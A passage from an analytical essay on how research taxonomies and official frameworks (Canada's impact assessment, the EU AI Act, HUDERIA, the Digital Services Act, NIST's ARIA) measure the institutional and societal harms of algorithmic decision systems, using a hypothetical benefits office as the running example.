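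The advice is less detailed for larger effects. For surveillance and military uses, which fall under concentration of authority, Solaiman and colleagues suggest counting the devices sold or systems deployed "as a brute force measure", and warn that secrecy can make even this difficult. A count is also a poor measure of the power a system gives one group over another. Two cities that each install 100 face recognition cameras would have the same count, even if one requires police to get a warrant before running a search and lets suspects challenge a match, and the other does neither.

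They are more specific about trust and recommend repeating surveys over time, which at least provides a baseline. However, a fall in trust could mean that people have learned something true, as they did about Enron and Volkswagen.

For *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, finishing in July 2022, and sorted the harms described in them into five types. Representational harms demean or erase social groups, and allocative harms deprive people of resources or opportunities. Quality-of-service harms occur when a product works worse for some groups. Interpersonal harms include loss of privacy and control, and societal harms affect whole systems such as culture, politics or the environment.

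Shelby and colleagues classify damage to how a nation's institutions or services function as political and civic harm, which is one kind of societal harm. They note that societal harms often build up indirectly and need not come from any single incident. Institutional harm fits this description well, so a database of incidents would tend to miss it.

Sorting the effects of the benefits office's second year into these types shows both the use and the limits of a taxonomy. The lost income resembles an allocative harm. The paperwork resembles "increased labor", although Shelby and colleagues use this term for extra work that falls on particular social groups, and the office burdens everyone it flags. Claimants' difficulty contesting decisions counts as loss of control, and dismissing the staff who check claims could count as political and civic harm. An evaluator using the list would probably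 notice more than one who checked only for bias. But the list divides the effects of a single decision, to make claimants prove their entitlement, among four types of harm.

All three research frameworks leave the trigger, the standard of evidence and the consequences largely to whoever adopts them. Weidinger and colleagues argue that evaluation should be routine and have real consequences, but researchers can't impose those consequences.

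### What researchers and developers measure

In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) used the five types to find out which harms researchers could measure. They searched two large computing databases for papers from January 2017 to August 2023, and added others through citations and experts' suggestions until February 2024. From 257 papers, they extracted 791 measures of whether an AI system follows ethical principles. Fairness accounted for 46% of the measures, and 57% assessed the model itself.

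All 205 measures that relate to societal harm deal with either loss of information or environmental damage. Of these, 139 measure aspects of transparency, such as whether users understand an explanation of a prediction. None measures cultural, socio-economic, or political and civic harm.

That zero applies to computing papers that propose a measure of an ethical principle, so it would not include an auditor's count of reversed decisions or a law professor's study of tribunal rulings. Some relevant measures also appear under other headings. Several papers measure how often people accept a system's suggestions, which is the opposite of the override rate. Rismani and colleagues treat this as a sign of possible harm to the user, who may rely on the system too much. An evaluator could use the same figure, with the extra data that override rates need, to study whether officials still exercise judgement.

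Their review also borrows useful terms from system-safety analysis. An attribute is something an evaluator can observe, a criterion is the limit it should stay within, and a hazard is the state of being outside that limit. In the benefits office, the attribute could be the share of wrongful stops that the office corrects on appeal, with a criterion of at least 40%. If the share is 13%, the office has a hazard, even if nobody has yet shown that a family lost its home.

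Someone still has to choose the 40%, and researchers have mostly avoided such choices. Only 213 of the measures (27%) came with an explicit criterion. Rismani and colleagues also found no case of anyone tracing a measurement of one component, such as a model, to harm that users experienced.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with new models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored the reporting in each of Solaiman and colleagues' seven base categories from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result in context). Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

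The gap is partly due to how the researchers found their sources. They generally included an outside study because it evaluated one of the subjects, while a developer's report scored zero on any subject it left out. The scores also measure how much detail a source gives, so a thorough account of a bad test can score 3.

Developers' reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although they had already shown that they could report them. Only 8% of their release reports covered the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. One of the ten people Reuel and colleagues interviewed from organisations that develop models said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

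Reuel and colleagues excluded effects on society, including the concentration of authority, from their large review because these depend on how an organisation uses a model. A developer can't know which welfare office will adopt its model, or whether the office will stop payments when the model flags someone. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means the review can't show whether anyone examined such effects. The organisation that uses the system is better placed to examine them, and governments have begun to require this.

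### Five official frameworks

Anyone writing an official framework has to settle practical questions that researchers can leave open. The table compares Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the fundamental rights assessment in the EU's AI Act, HUDERIA, a method from the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation separate from the EU), the systemic-risk reports that the EU's Digital Services Act requires, and ARIA, a testing programme run by the US standards agency NIST.

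| Framework | Trigger | What it covers | Evidence | After deployment | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's assessment | A federal department plans to automate all or part of a decision | Rights, health, economic interests, the environment | The department's answers to a questionnaire | Update when the system's function or scope changes | A higher score brings stricter duties |
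| EU rights assessment | First use of a covered high-risk system | Process, people affected, risks, oversight, complaints | The user organisation's own description | Update when the facts change | A regulator receives the results, but there is no pass mark |
| HUDERIA | A government or organisation adopts it | Human rights, democracy, the rule of law | Analysis of the context and consultation | Repeated review | A plan to prevent or repair harm |
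| EU systemic-risk reports | Every year for very large platforms, and before risky new features | Illegal content, rights, elections, public debate, health | The platform's assessment and an independent audit | Yearly | Duty to reduce the risk, with possible fines |
| ARIA | A developer volunteers an application | How the application behaves and how people use it | Model tests, attempts to break it, field tests | A fixed exercise | Results, without a penalty |

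Canada's framework scores judgements about a system and uses the total to assign the system to one of four levels. The questions include whether the stakes are very high, whether the effects are reversible and whether the department has made someone accountable for the system (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*).

Under the 2024 scoring rules, a department could sometimes remove the requirement for a human decision by having good procedures for data and consultation, without showing how many people had managed to appeal. The rules took 15% off a system's raw score if the department earned at least 80% of the available points for precautions. For a system with a raw score of 55%, this deduction meant moving from Level III, where a person had to make the final decision, to Level II, where software could make it.

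Departments publish their completed assessments. One, from Canada's immigration department, covers software that sorts applications for temporary visas from abroad. The software can find routine applicants eligible, but only an officer can refuse someone. To find out whether the sorting changed how officers treated the remaining applicants, an evaluator would also need refusal rates and waiting times from before and after the software was introduced.

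The EU's rights assessment comes closer to covering the regime around a system. Article 27 of the AI Act applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers. They must describe the process in which they will use a high-risk system, the harm it could do, who will oversee it and how people can complain. They must also update the description when it goes out of date. The benefits office would therefore have to report that it had started stopping payments in response to a flag, even though its software had not changed. It would not have to report how many of the 600 people with valid claims got their money back.

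No organisation has yet had to complete one of these assessments under the Act. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in June the European Parliament adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new deadline for standalone high-risk systems as 2 December 2027. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), a timeline updated this October, gives 2028 as the year the Act will take full effect.

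HUDERIA, which the Council of Europe's committee on AI adopted in November 2024, has the broadest aims. Assessors consider how grave a harm would be, how many people it would reach, whether anyone could undo it and how likely it is. These questions suit institutional harm, which can be hard to undo. The benefits office, for example, can pay arrears but can't easily replace experienced staff. However, HUDERIA is guidance, and governments may use other methods. Assessors also still have to find their own way to measure whether a system weakens the rule of law.

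The Digital Services Act has the strongest enforcement of the five. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly outside audit and publish their reports. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The first reports came out in late 2024.

Temu's risk assessment shows why outside evidence matters. In July 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that the shopping platform had not properly assessed the risk of illegal goods. Temu had relied on general information about the industry. The Commission organised test purchases and concluded that shoppers were very likely to come across baby toys and small electronics that broke EU rules. Effects on elections and public debate are much harder to check in this way, because researchers must estimate what would have happened without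 the platform.

NIST launched ARIA in 2024 to study how people use AI applications under realistic conditions, alongside tests of the models themselves. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) likewise recommends measures that apply to real-world performance. The pilot's tasks were discussing television programmes without spoiling the plot, planning meals and giving travel advice. In Weidinger and colleagues' terms, its field tests covered human interaction but nothing beyond it. No organisation was making decisions about the participants, so the pilot could not have revealed a closed appeal route.

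### How assessors construct the impacts they count

Even a compulsory assessment depends on what the assessor counts. Metcalf and colleagues distinguish a harm, which happens to people, from an impact, which is a category that assessors and those who judge their work have agreed to measure. For example, an environmental assessor compares the pollution expected in a river with and without the project. The harm is that people fall ill or lose a place to fish. The pollution figure is a proxy for that harm, and somebody has to establish the link between them.

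For Metcalf and colleagues, impacts are still real, and so are the 2,400 weeks without payment in the benefits office. But the total would be the same whether 600 people each went four weeks without money or 200 people each went 12 weeks, and people in the second group are far more likely to lose their homes. An assessor who reports only total weeks leaves out this difference.

A completed assessment of Facebook's effect on human rights in Myanmar shows how much such assessments can leave out. Facebook commissioned it in 2018 from a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility. Critics had accused the company of playing a key role in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The consultants followed established human rights categories. Under the right to security, for example, they recorded that Facebook might fail to find and remove accounts that incited violence.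 According to Metcalf and colleagues, the report mentioned genocide only twice and did not mention the refugee crisis at all.

Together with public pressure, the assessment led Facebook to remove accounts belonging to Myanmar's military leaders. Facebook also published the report, which companies rarely do. But nobody outside Facebook could require it to do more, and the assessment began after the violence it might have helped prevent.

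Every measure stands in for something else, including the appeal rates and backlogs that this field relies on, so the argument is a reason to check measures rather than abandon them. Metcalf and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of expertise and consulting the people affected. In environmental work, a chemist can trace a toxin through groundwater, a doctor can explain what it does to the body, and a psychologist can study how exposed children learn. The benefits office could similarly match suspension dates to rent arrears and evictions, and ask claimants what else to look for.

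### Who judges the assessment

Metcalf and colleagues argue that accountability requires an actor who explains a system and a forum that can question the explanation and demand changes. Under American environmental law, a company that wants to build something answers to a separate agency. But a company that commissions a human rights assessment usually decides for itself which findings to act on, and many agencies also judge their own privacy assessments.

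Self-assessment has advantages because the organisation has the records and can change its plans before anyone is affected. Reuel and colleagues note that only developers can report authoritatively on where their data came from or what their computing cost. Metcalf and colleagues accept that self-study is better than none. But an organisation that judges itself may gradually come to decide what its duty means, much as New York's employers decide whether the city's hiring law covers them.

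There is evidence that outsiders can bring about change even without legal power. Joy Buolamwini's Gender Shades project tested commercial face analysis products and found them least accurate for darker-skinned women. A year later, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji compared those products with others the project had not tested, and Metcalf and colleagues report that the audited products were significantly less biased. However, outsiders could find this bias by submitting photographs, and that kind of test could not have revealed that Australia's welfare managers were not acting on tribunal rulings.

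Governments must also decide which organisation should carry out the assessment. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both houses of the UK Parliament, argues that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. Those organisations often have fewer resources and are not best placed to identify risks. The committee wants a dedicated AI law and a new regulator, and it wants responsibility to rest with those best able to prevent harm.

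This argument is convincing for faults in a model, which a welfare office may be unable to detect. It is weaker for the rules around the model. For example, HMRC itself chose to suspend Child Benefit before checking whether people had moved abroad. The developer should therefore be responsible for how the system performs, and the organisation using it for what it does with the result. A regulator could check both without repeating all the work. It could draw a random sample of cases, as the American health inspector general did with insurers' denials, and compare what happened in them with the organisation's account.

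### Vague duties and fixed costs

The broader and vaguer a duty is, the easier it can be to satisfy on paper without changing anything in practice. If an office must assess its system's effect on the rule of law, it can write that the risk is low, and a reviewer will struggle to prove otherwise. Under a narrow duty, an office can report every required figure and still do harm that those figures don't cover.

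Other critics, such as Raposo (2026) in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argue that the AI Act already places excessive demands on high-risk systems. Raposo describes this year's amendments as "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly allow more time. According to Mills, the European Commission estimates the extra cost of compliance at €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. The rights assessment would be only part of this cost.

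Whether that cost is high depends on how many people the system affects. Spread over one year of cases, it is €2.39 to €4.04 a claim for the benefits office, which has 10,000 claims, and €119 to €202 a case for a small agency with 200. The small agency might then abandon a useful tool, or pay a consultant for a standard document from which a regulator would learn very little. A fixed cost is therefore a good argument for lighter duties on small, low-stakes systems, but not for exempting a national welfare service.

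A short list of figures could reduce both problems. For example, a benefits office could report how many payments it stops before establishing the facts, how long people wait to get them back, and how many stops were wrong in a random sample of unappealed cases. Any change in who must prove what would require a new report, even if the software stayed the same. To catch harms that the figures miss, the office could also publish a statement written by claimants' representatives, such as Amsterdam's Participation Council, without letting managers edit it.

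The delay in Europe gives legislators time to write such a list. But organisations will go on adopting systems before December 2027, and those that don't record a baseline first can't recover it later. Raposo's complaint about burdens omits this drawback of the delay.
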